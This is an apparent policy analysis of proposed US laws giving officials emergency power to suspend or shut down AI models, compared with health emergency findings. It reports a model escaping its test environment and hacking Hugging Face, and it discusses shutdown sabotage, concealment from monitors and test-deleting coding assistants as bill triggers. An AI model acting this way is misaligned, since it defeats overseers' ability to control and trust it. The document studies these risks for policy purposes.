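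In August, five senators asked for much of what both groups wanted in a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns and said it could not be passive about dangerous models. But they wanted Congress to create a public framework that would still let the government act quickly. They also asked what notice a company would receive, how it could present technical evidence, and how it could appeal. By then, members of Congress had introduced the first bills to give the government an explicit emergency power over AI.

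## Bills that would create an AI emergency finding

House members introduced two of those bills on July 23, 2026, each with Democratic and Republican leaders. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend an AI model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after establishing that an incident has occurred.

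### Imminent catastrophic risk

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, so the Secretary could stop a company from using a model it had never released.

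The bill defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the possible harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the figure as "50+", but under the bill's wording exactly 50 would not be enough.) The incident must also involve a model that does one of the following:

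- gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An "imminent catastrophic risk" is defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which is a lower bar than the word "imminent" suggests. A catastrophic risk is a chance of future harm, so a model could pose one today even if the harm were years away. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a Secretary who wanted to act early would have a good argument from the text.

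The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons. Section 319 requires neither. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using them must accompany the finding. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary who never did could skip the assessment.

### From a provisional order to a court

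The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the risk was too imminent to wait.

The order could apply to a whole model, or only to certain users, certain uses or use without certain safeguards. It would have to describe the danger and state the criteria for lifting the restrictions. If the company could remove the danger, the order would have to describe how. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the restrictions would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

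The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. The Secretary could not issue another one on the same facts. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make the full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. HHS renewed the opioid emergency for years with the same sentence, which this rule would not have allowed.

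The Secretary must lift an order once its criteria are met or the imminent risk has passed. A company can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

The federal district court in Washington, D.C., could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, and either side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there. But except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed it. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and a similar shutdown under Section 8 could end without a final order, so it might never come before a judge. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, but not provisional ones. Congress would receive both within three days.

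Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an order that bypassed it. Section 8 might not have prevented the June order, because Secretary Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and the government could argue that this is a different reason from imminent catastrophic risk.

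### Vaccine law for AI inspectors

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by Commerce. If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act protects these verifiers from lawsuits with language from the PREP Act, the law that shields makers of vaccines and other countermeasures. If a catastrophe involved a model that a licensed verifier had assessed, people could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill uses the PREP Act's definition of willful misconduct, 42 U.S.C. 247d-6d(c)(1). Plaintiffs would need clear and convincing evidence, as they do under the PREP Act, and could not demand documents until a judge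 had ruled on any motion to dismiss. A verifier that had met its obligations and followed Commerce's rules and guidance could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

Under FRONTIER, a verifier's immunity would come with its license, without a separate declaration like the one the PREP Act requires. The immunity provision also has no compensation program for injured people, but it covers only verifiers, so it would not stop anyone from suing the developer.

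There is a strong case for giving verifiers some protection from lawsuits. A firm that inspects models for a fee could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and insurers might refuse to cover the firm, as they refused to cover the swine flu vaccine in 1976. But the government is relying on verifiers for careful judgment, and the threat of a lawsuit is one reason to be careful. The bill partly makes up for reducing that threat by requiring Commerce to revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turn out to have unacceptable risks. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a reason to report problems, though liability for ordinary negligence would give them an additional reason.

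### An incident that "has occurred"

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, order them to shut the systems down. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

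The Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and
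4. loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires harm. The fourth is very broad, since a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make a program look finished is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary's response must be proportionate to the incident, so a deleted test should not lead to a national shutdown. The bill also directs Homeland Security to consider milder steps when it writes its rules, such as slowing a system down or switching users to an earlier version.

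| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What the official must find | An imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has occurred |
| Written reasons for the company | Required | Not required |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit stated |
| First challenge | Hearing, with a decision in 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision in 5 days |
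| Court review | After a final order | Available at once, in the D.C. Circuit |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

If the Secretary of Homeland Security did not answer a company's petition in time, the petition would fail. But the company could go to the appeals court within 60 days of the date of the order, without waiting for a final order as it would under FRONTIER. Homeland Security would also have to report to Congress on its determination, though the bill sets no deadline.

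### The July 2026 test

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites an incident from the same month in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The sponsors say their bill addresses this incident, but the bill's wording makes that uncertain.

The Kill Switch Act counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI could argue that everything the model did was part of a test. The government's best reply is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the environment was no longer controlled once the model had left it. Hugging Face was also a real company, not part of a simulation.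 But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the event falls under that phrase.

If the exclusion did not apply, loss of control would be the most likely trigger. Whether the incident qualified might depend on what the model was trying to do. If it broke into Hugging Face to complete a task that OpenAI had set, the company could say it had intended the goal but not the method. The government could reply that the definition also includes a system altering safety restrictions without permission, which escaping a test environment closely resembles. The damage trigger would be harder to meet, because the sponsors mention no deaths or large losses.

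The break-in probably was a covered incident, but a company facing a shutdown would have good reason to dispute that in court. Congress could settle the question by ending the exclusion when a system leaves its test environment. The gap matters because tests have produced some of the incidents that most worry lawmakers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies.

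FRONTIER's Section 8 covers development and internal use, with no exclusion for testing. GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct also fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, since the model evaded its developer's control and appears to have carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But the reported scale of the break-in was far below the threshold, so the Secretary would have to find a material risk that the model would contribute to a much larger disaster if OpenAI kept using it. A model that can break into one technology company might be able to break into a hospital network or a bank, so a provisional order would have been defensible in the first days. A final order would have needed evidence about what the model could do to such targets, and a reason to think that OpenAI's repairs were not enough.

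The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act are even less convincing when they say that it addresses the June dispute over Anthropic's models, because the known evidence in June concerned a weakness in safeguards, and nobody had reported a model out of control. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill's emergency power requires more than a credible risk. That phrase appears only in the guidance for Homeland Security's rules on shutdown technology.

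### Staff, money and warning

Under FRONTIER, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The Secretary would have to consult the official before making an emergency finding, but could ignore the advice. The Secretary could also choose the officer who hears a company's challenge. A single decision-maker can act quickly, and a court could later review the written reasons. But for up to 45 days, a company could challenge the merits of an order only before the department that issued it.

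The bill also provides no money, although the Under Secretary would have just 180 days to write three sets of rules. Developers would hire the verifiers at their own expense, and Congress normally funds agencies through separate laws. But Congress does not always provide the money, and it has left the Public Health Emergency Fund nearly empty. An office without enough specialists would struggle to produce a technical assessment in 45 days.

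A more serious gap is that the Secretary might not be warned about a dangerous model. The Secretary could issue an order against any frontier developer, but the 72-hour duty to refer a dangerous model applies only to the verifiers that the largest developers, probably about five companies, must hire. A smaller developer would have to report a serious incident to the Under Secretary, who would not have to pass the report on. The Secretary, like the HHS Secretary under Section 319, would not have to act on it. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment of one of the largest developers but would have no subpoena power, which the Kill Switch Act gives to Homeland Security.

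FRONTIER's sponsors defend its lighter treatment of smaller companies. Rep. Obernolte told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models, and his office quotes his colleague Scott Peters calling it "targeted". That focus is a good reason to spare a start-up the cost of a permanent verifier, but not a reason to let the Under Secretary keep an alarming report from the Secretary, since requiring the referral would cost the start-up nothing.

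Both bills could also miss dangerous models as technology improves. FRONTIER covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the Under Secretary could raise that amount but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, some will fall outside the law. The Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current prices. A system that costs $150 million today would no longer be covered if prices halved, unless Homeland Security changed the definition in one of its annual updates.

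The Kill Switch Act is also unclear about which revenue counts. It covers a company that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular system involved, the Act would not have covered a new model like GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, because the model had earned nothing in 2025. Homeland Security would surely read the phrase to include a company's other large AI systems, but Congress should state this in the bill.

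### The newer proposals

By early December, members of Congress had made stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

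| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary's finding that an incident has occurred | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Power to block dangerous models | Released by Trahan; Obernolte is not a sponsor |
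| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency orders and safety standards | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block a model over a foreseeable, imminent risk | Never introduced; the company plans to revise it |

The revised FRONTIER Act drops one of the most disputed parts of the July version, a provision that would have overridden state rules on frontier AI transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors named laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets in their summary of that version. None of the three newer proposals would displace stronger state laws. Trahan's revision has for now lost Obernolte, its leading Republican, though she says she is still talking to him. Hashim and colleagues call the revised act the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

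The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a new model, so an emergency finding would be less important for new models. The government would no longer have to show that a new model was dangerous enough to stop. The government would still need a way to deal with a model that turned out to be dangerous after approval.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them, and would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Jacobs describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" and meant for a "serious and immediate danger". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The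 delay would also weaken the emergency orders, because for more than a year the Secretary would have to judge dangers without most of the new testing system.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

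These thresholds are almost the same as FRONTIER's, but the draft is weaker in other ways. Evaluators would register with Commerce instead of needing a license. The government would also have to convince a court before it could block a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under FRONTIER, the Secretary's order would take effect first and a court could review it later.

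Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and could keep Congress from passing anything stronger. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies" it had promoted since June. The company later said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

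Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting a power the government had just used against it. Its experience in June also gives it a fair argument for a clear threshold and an independent judge. But requiring a court hearing before any order is risky when a model may already be attacking someone. FRONTIER's sequence is better suited to an emergency, as long as a judge can review the first order within days.

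### Prospects in Congress

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up FRONTIER in September, according to Kelley. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) does not suggest that this was about to change.

The Senate was no faster. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned his own kill switch bill, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley had other AI proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals.

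The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

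## Which features of health emergency findings carry over to AI

Congress designed health emergency findings for storms, germs and medicines, so an AI law could use only some of their features. The table compares four of these findings with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude models and the two House bills introduced the following month.

| Finding | Who decides | Standard | Evidence | Consequences | Duration | Court review |
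|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 319 determination | HHS Secretary | A public health emergency exists | No written evidence required | Hiring, grants, relief from rules | 90 days, renewable without limit | No known ruling |
| Material threat determination | Homeland Security Secretary | An agent threatens the population enough to affect national security | Classified assessment | Advance purchase of countermeasures | No end date | No known ruling |
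| Emergency use authorization | A cabinet secretary, then the HHS Secretary, then the FDA | An emergency or significant potential for one; the product "may be effective" | Available science, with published reasons | Use of an unapproved product | Until the circumstances end | Mostly barred |
| PREP Act declaration | HHS Secretary | An emergency or a credible risk of one | Reasons reported to Congress | Immunity from most lawsuits | Set by the Secretary, often years | Barred, except perhaps on constitutional claims |
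| June 2026 Claude order | Commerce Secretary | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Unpublished | Two models offline worldwide | No end date; lifted after 18 days | Lawsuit dropped before a ruling |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written findings for a final order | Suspension or limits on a model | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | After a final order |
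| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No written reasons for the company | Shutdown or milder steps | No limit stated | Available at once |

### The Astra test

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on December 1, 2026, gives a case for comparing these findings. It describes attacks by OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of an invented company. The institute spent five months building the network and, unlike in its earlier networks, did not plant a weak route for models to find.

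GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test conditions limit what an official could conclude from this. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show how the models perform in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. The test network had automated defenses but no security team responding to the attack. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models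 more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login details.

Because of the setup error, the test is better evidence that Astra can take over a network from the inside than that it can break in from the internet. A security team might also have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack. However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than this test measured.

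The security firm Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It found that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The institute found that the model could compromise Zero Energy. The findings disagree probably because the targets and starting conditions differed.

### Four findings for one model

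If Congress had created an AI version of each health finding, the one modeled on Section 319 would let an official declare an AI emergency in one sentence. The Astra result would be a weak reason to do so, because it showed what a model can do, not that attacks had begun. HHS acts before hurricanes reach land, but forecasters can predict roughly where and when a storm will arrive. The declaration would bring quick hiring, emergency contracts and relief from deadlines, which could help a hospital that had to take its systems offline to install security patches. Section 319 itself might cover a cyberattack that closed hospitals, but ASPR's list has no determination for any cyberattack, not even the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which disrupted pharmacies and medical payments nationwide.

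A material threat determination is a closer match. Homeland Security models a plausible attack without evidence that anyone plans it. The British institute did something similar, except that it could carry out the attack in a simulation. The official would still need an estimate of the damage, since nobody measured what the same intrusion would do to a hospital group or an electricity supplier. The finding would then let the government buy defenses in advance, for example by paying engineers to fix flaws in widely used software or signing contracts with firms that restore damaged networks.

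An AI version of emergency use authorization would require three decisions. First, an official would determine that there was significant potential for serious AI-assisted attacks, a finding the test supports. Second, an official would declare that this potential justified special access to restricted models. Third, a technical agency would decide whether particular defenders should get a version of Astra with fewer refusals. The test helps little with the third decision because it measured how well the model attacks, not how well it helps defenders.

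This authorization would also permit little that isn't already legal today. Emergency use authorization is valuable because selling an unapproved drug is illegal, but no law requires OpenAI to get approval before sharing a model. According to Thesis9, the company already offers approved security users a less restricted version through a program called Daybreak. An authorization would matter more if Congress required approval before release, or if an order had taken the model offline.

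A declaration like those under the PREP Act would need only a credible risk of a future emergency, and the Astra result would easily meet that standard. The declaration could protect a security firm from liability if it accidentally crashed a hospital's network while testing it with the model. But the hospital and its patients would lose their claims against the firm, so Congress would also have to decide who should compensate them.

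None of these four findings would let an official take Astra off the market.

### Acting before harm

Making a finding before any harm occurs carries over well to AI, because some defenses take a long time to build. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as a relatively easy case. Companies such as Mozilla used a private version to find and patch flaws, so a few weeks' warning might have been enough. If a model could help someone design a pathogen, the country would need vaccines, protective equipment and better disease surveillance, all of which take much longer.

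Officials can also get better evidence about AI hazards than about most biological ones. They can run a model against a simulated network many times, changing one condition at a time, whereas they cannot release anthrax in a city to study its effects. The institute plans to do this with its next version, testing separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

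An official would have to make the finding quickly. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. An official could not have acted on the test under the AI Kill Switch Act, because the bill requires an incident outside structured testing.

The "significant potential" standard carries over less well. A loose standard does little harm when the result is more tests and medicines, as it was for pandemic flu. But any model very good at programming has significant potential to help hackers, so an official could use it to shut down almost any leading model.

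A restraining power needs a standard based on what a model can do, and OpenAI has written one for its own use. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The institute's results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical.

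The standard can't rest on capability alone, because the danger also depends on who can use it. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. This is only a rough illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI monitors accounts and restricts risky ones. But it shows why an official would need to test the safeguards as well as the model.

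### Deciders and deadlines

Congress often has one official identify a health threat and another choose the response. Separating these jobs would be useful for AI too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did both for Anthropic's models. If a separate technical body had to sign its own finding, outsiders could see whether officials had followed the evidence or overruled it.

Departments that decide separately can also get in each other's way, as Homeland Security and HHS did over biological threats. Two departments with no agreed procedure would do even worse during a 15-hour attack. Congress could let one official issue an order that lasts a few days and allow an extension only if the technical body makes a finding.

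Short terms matter more for AI than for most health threats because the evidence goes out of date faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and its newer models beat a network that Sol could not. An order based on July's tests would have missed the danger by November. Conversely, restricting one company's model achieves much less once defenders have fixed the relevant flaws or many other models have the same abilities.

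Short terms for emergency findings work only if renewal requires new evidence. HHS renewed the opioid emergency 35 times with almost no explanation, and few people had reason to object because the determination imposed little on anyone. A company whose model was suspended would object immediately. Its objection would be a natural check on an AI finding, provided the company can see the evidence and someone independent hears the objection.

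### Access, immunity and money for defenders

Emergency use authorization is a good model for giving defenders access to a dangerous system, because the FDA can limit who receives a product. The Commerce Department did something similar when it let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the other controls.

Cyber defenders have a strong case for access to AI. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But if an official chooses which defenders get access, others will go without, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

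Those given access should also have to report results from the first day. The hydroxychloroquine authorization had no such requirement and produced almost no useful evidence. Defenders could report how many flaws a model found, how many they fixed and whether the model damaged anything. Officials could then use these reports to decide whether to widen or end access.

Liability protection is the feature least suited to AI. Congress gave vaccine makers immunity because some companies had refused to make vaccines without it. AI developers already release powerful models without special immunity, so there is no such shortage to fix, and immunity would remove one of their reasons to be careful. The case for immunity is stronger for a security firm that, at the government's request, helps a hospital during a cyberattack. Even then, Congress should fund compensation in advance, because the PREP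 Act's program has left thousands of injured people waiting for theirs.

The need for funding carries over most simply. An emergency determination without money did little to help the Zika response, and an AI office would have the same problem if Congress gave it emergency powers but no budget. The Astra test shows where the money would go. Each run was cheap, but building the network took five months, so an agency that hired staff only after an emergency began would have no test ready. CDC's infectious disease reserve, which has regular deposits and closer supervision, is a better model than the nearly empty Public Health Emergency Fund.

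### Where AI is different

Health findings mostly loosen rules, but an AI finding may stop one company from selling its main product. This changes how sure an official needs to be. As with outbreaks, acting is justified when the probability of serious harm is above *F* / (*F* + *D*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *D* is the harm that acting early would prevent. If *D* is only three times *F*, that probability must be above 25 percent.

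Shutting down a widely used model raises *F*, because customers lose a tool they rely on and other developers may be afraid to release their own. It can also lower *D*, because a shutdown order prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from another model. Anthropic made this second argument in June, and any law should require an official to answer it.

The developer also holds much of the evidence. CDC learns about outbreaks from doctors and laboratories across the country, none of whom own the virus. The British institute could test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards before the model's release only because OpenAI supplied that version. *After Mythos*, a policy memo on AI and national security by Rosen and Covino, points out that companies often use their most capable models internally and that outside testing of those models is voluntary and uneven.

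A power to shut models down could make this problem worse. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that after June, executives who discovered a dangerous biological ability might hesitate to tell the government. An emergency power therefore needs a duty to report such discoveries, with penalties for hiding them. It also needs to give companies some assurance that they will not lose a product for weeks if they report a problem and fix it quickly.

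Models can also be copied. The FDA can stop sales of a drug because each manufacturer needs its permission. Under the federal rules in the eCFR, when the HHS Secretary suspends a drug as an imminent hazard, approvals for its generic copies are suspended too. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model and train away its safeguards. The government can order a company to switch off a closed model like Astra, which runs on servers the company controls. It has to restrain an open model before release, because afterwards it can only help people defend themselves.

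Finally, nobody has a case count for AI-assisted attacks. When Secretary Azar declared the COVID-19 emergency, he knew of seven patients who had tested positive. A company that finds an intruder in its network usually cannot tell whether an AI system helped. The evidence so far is mostly about general trends. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the rise largely to attackers combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said none of the weaknesses they used were new.

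That is a reason to help organizations fix old weaknesses, but it does not show that any particular model was involved. To link attacks to a model, an official would need victims and developers to report incidents in a common form, much as Arizona required health providers to report overdoses during its opioid emergency.

### Health findings that take a product away

Two less familiar health findings are closer to an AI shutdown because they restrain a product. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the HHS Secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary must give the manufacturer prompt notice and a chance at an expedited hearing. In 1977 the Secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly buildup of acid in the blood. Doctors sued in *Forsham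 v. Califano*, arguing that some patients needed the drug, but the judge refused to block the suspension. Under FDA rules, an imminent hazard can exist before anyone is injured if the danger is too serious to continue during a hearing. That would be a clearer test for AI than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk, because it depends on whether the danger can wait for the ordinary process.

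The other finding is temporary drug scheduling, which lets the Attorney General ban a substance to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Congress created it because traffickers kept selling slightly altered drugs before the government could ban them, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The government must give 30 days' notice, and an order generally lapses after two years, according to the regulation published by FindLaw. HHS (2026) announced temporary orders in December against 7-OH, a compound found in the kratom plant, and three related opioids. Temporary scheduling deals with altered copies, which is useful for AI, and it applies to every seller instead of one company. But nobody can challenge a temporary order directly in court, although the Supreme Court accepted that a defendant could contest one in a criminal trial. An AI version should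 give developers whose models go offline a way to get a hearing without breaking the law.

### Preparing for an AI emergency

Some proposals would prepare the government for an AI emergency without giving it power to shut models down. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through three scenarios: a model that escapes human control, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and users who get past a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. In the first, employees are worried about their company's new model but do not know whom in the government to tell. The paper therefore recommends regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by AI specialists, and auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. It also calls for a dedicated emergency unit, written plans with triggers for using them, and regular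 drills.

Like material threat assessments, these scenarios show that an event is plausible but not how likely it is. That is enough to justify a hotline or a drill, which cost little and would help in many different emergencies, but not an order against a company.

Rosen and Covino focus on expertise, proposing a reserve of experts with security clearances whom the government could call up at short notice, much as HHS activates its disaster medical teams. A rapid assessment council would convene these experts when an incident crossed a set severity level. The memo also recommends giving at least $84 million a year to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, and setting warning signs tied to planned responses. Rosen and Covino do not set the severity levels, which would be the hardest part, but the council could meet before anyone had proved that a model was dangerous.

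Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. They argue that without such tests, officials frightened by a powerful open model would have little choice but to ban it. They also recommend steps that would help against any pathogen, such as stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

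### The risk of abuse

Emergency powers attract abuse because they let officials avoid the ordinary process. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) told a Senate committee that presidents of both parties had used national emergencies to pursue long-term policies that Congress had opposed or failed to pass. As her main remedy, she proposes a vote in Congress within 30 days.

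Such a vote would be a good check on a broad AI emergency that gave officials new powers over a whole industry. It would work less well for an order against one model, because members would have to judge technical evidence about a single company, and that company could lobby them. A prompt hearing and an independent judge are better suited to such an order.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries more about gradual control than about one dramatic order. He expects officials to impose a harsh restriction, soften it after complaints and keep part of it, then repeat the process after the next scare. He argues that once the evidence is classified, as the June executive order on AI testing envisages, intelligence agencies can claim that only they are qualified to judge it. The agencies could also take longer over their tests, and a company might delay a release without receiving an order it could challenge.

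Some opponents of regulation would avoid this danger by creating no AI emergency power. Leicht and Phillips-Robins reply that officials who face an urgent threat will act anyway, on thin evidence and with whatever law they can find. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June supports their argument. A new law would add to officials' powers without restraining them unless it also stopped them from using older laws for the same purpose.

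Leicht accepts that many of the security risks are real and wants to divide the power to deal with them. He would keep civilian agencies involved, build up outside evaluators who are better at testing than the NSA, and have Congress pass a modest law soon, even if a slower one might be better written. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the September 11 attacks, as an example of how lawmakers give the executive more power when they wait for a crisis. The quick law he hoped for is now very unlikely because the current Congress is about to end. Until a law passes, officials who decide that another model is too dangerous will probably have to rely on export controls again.
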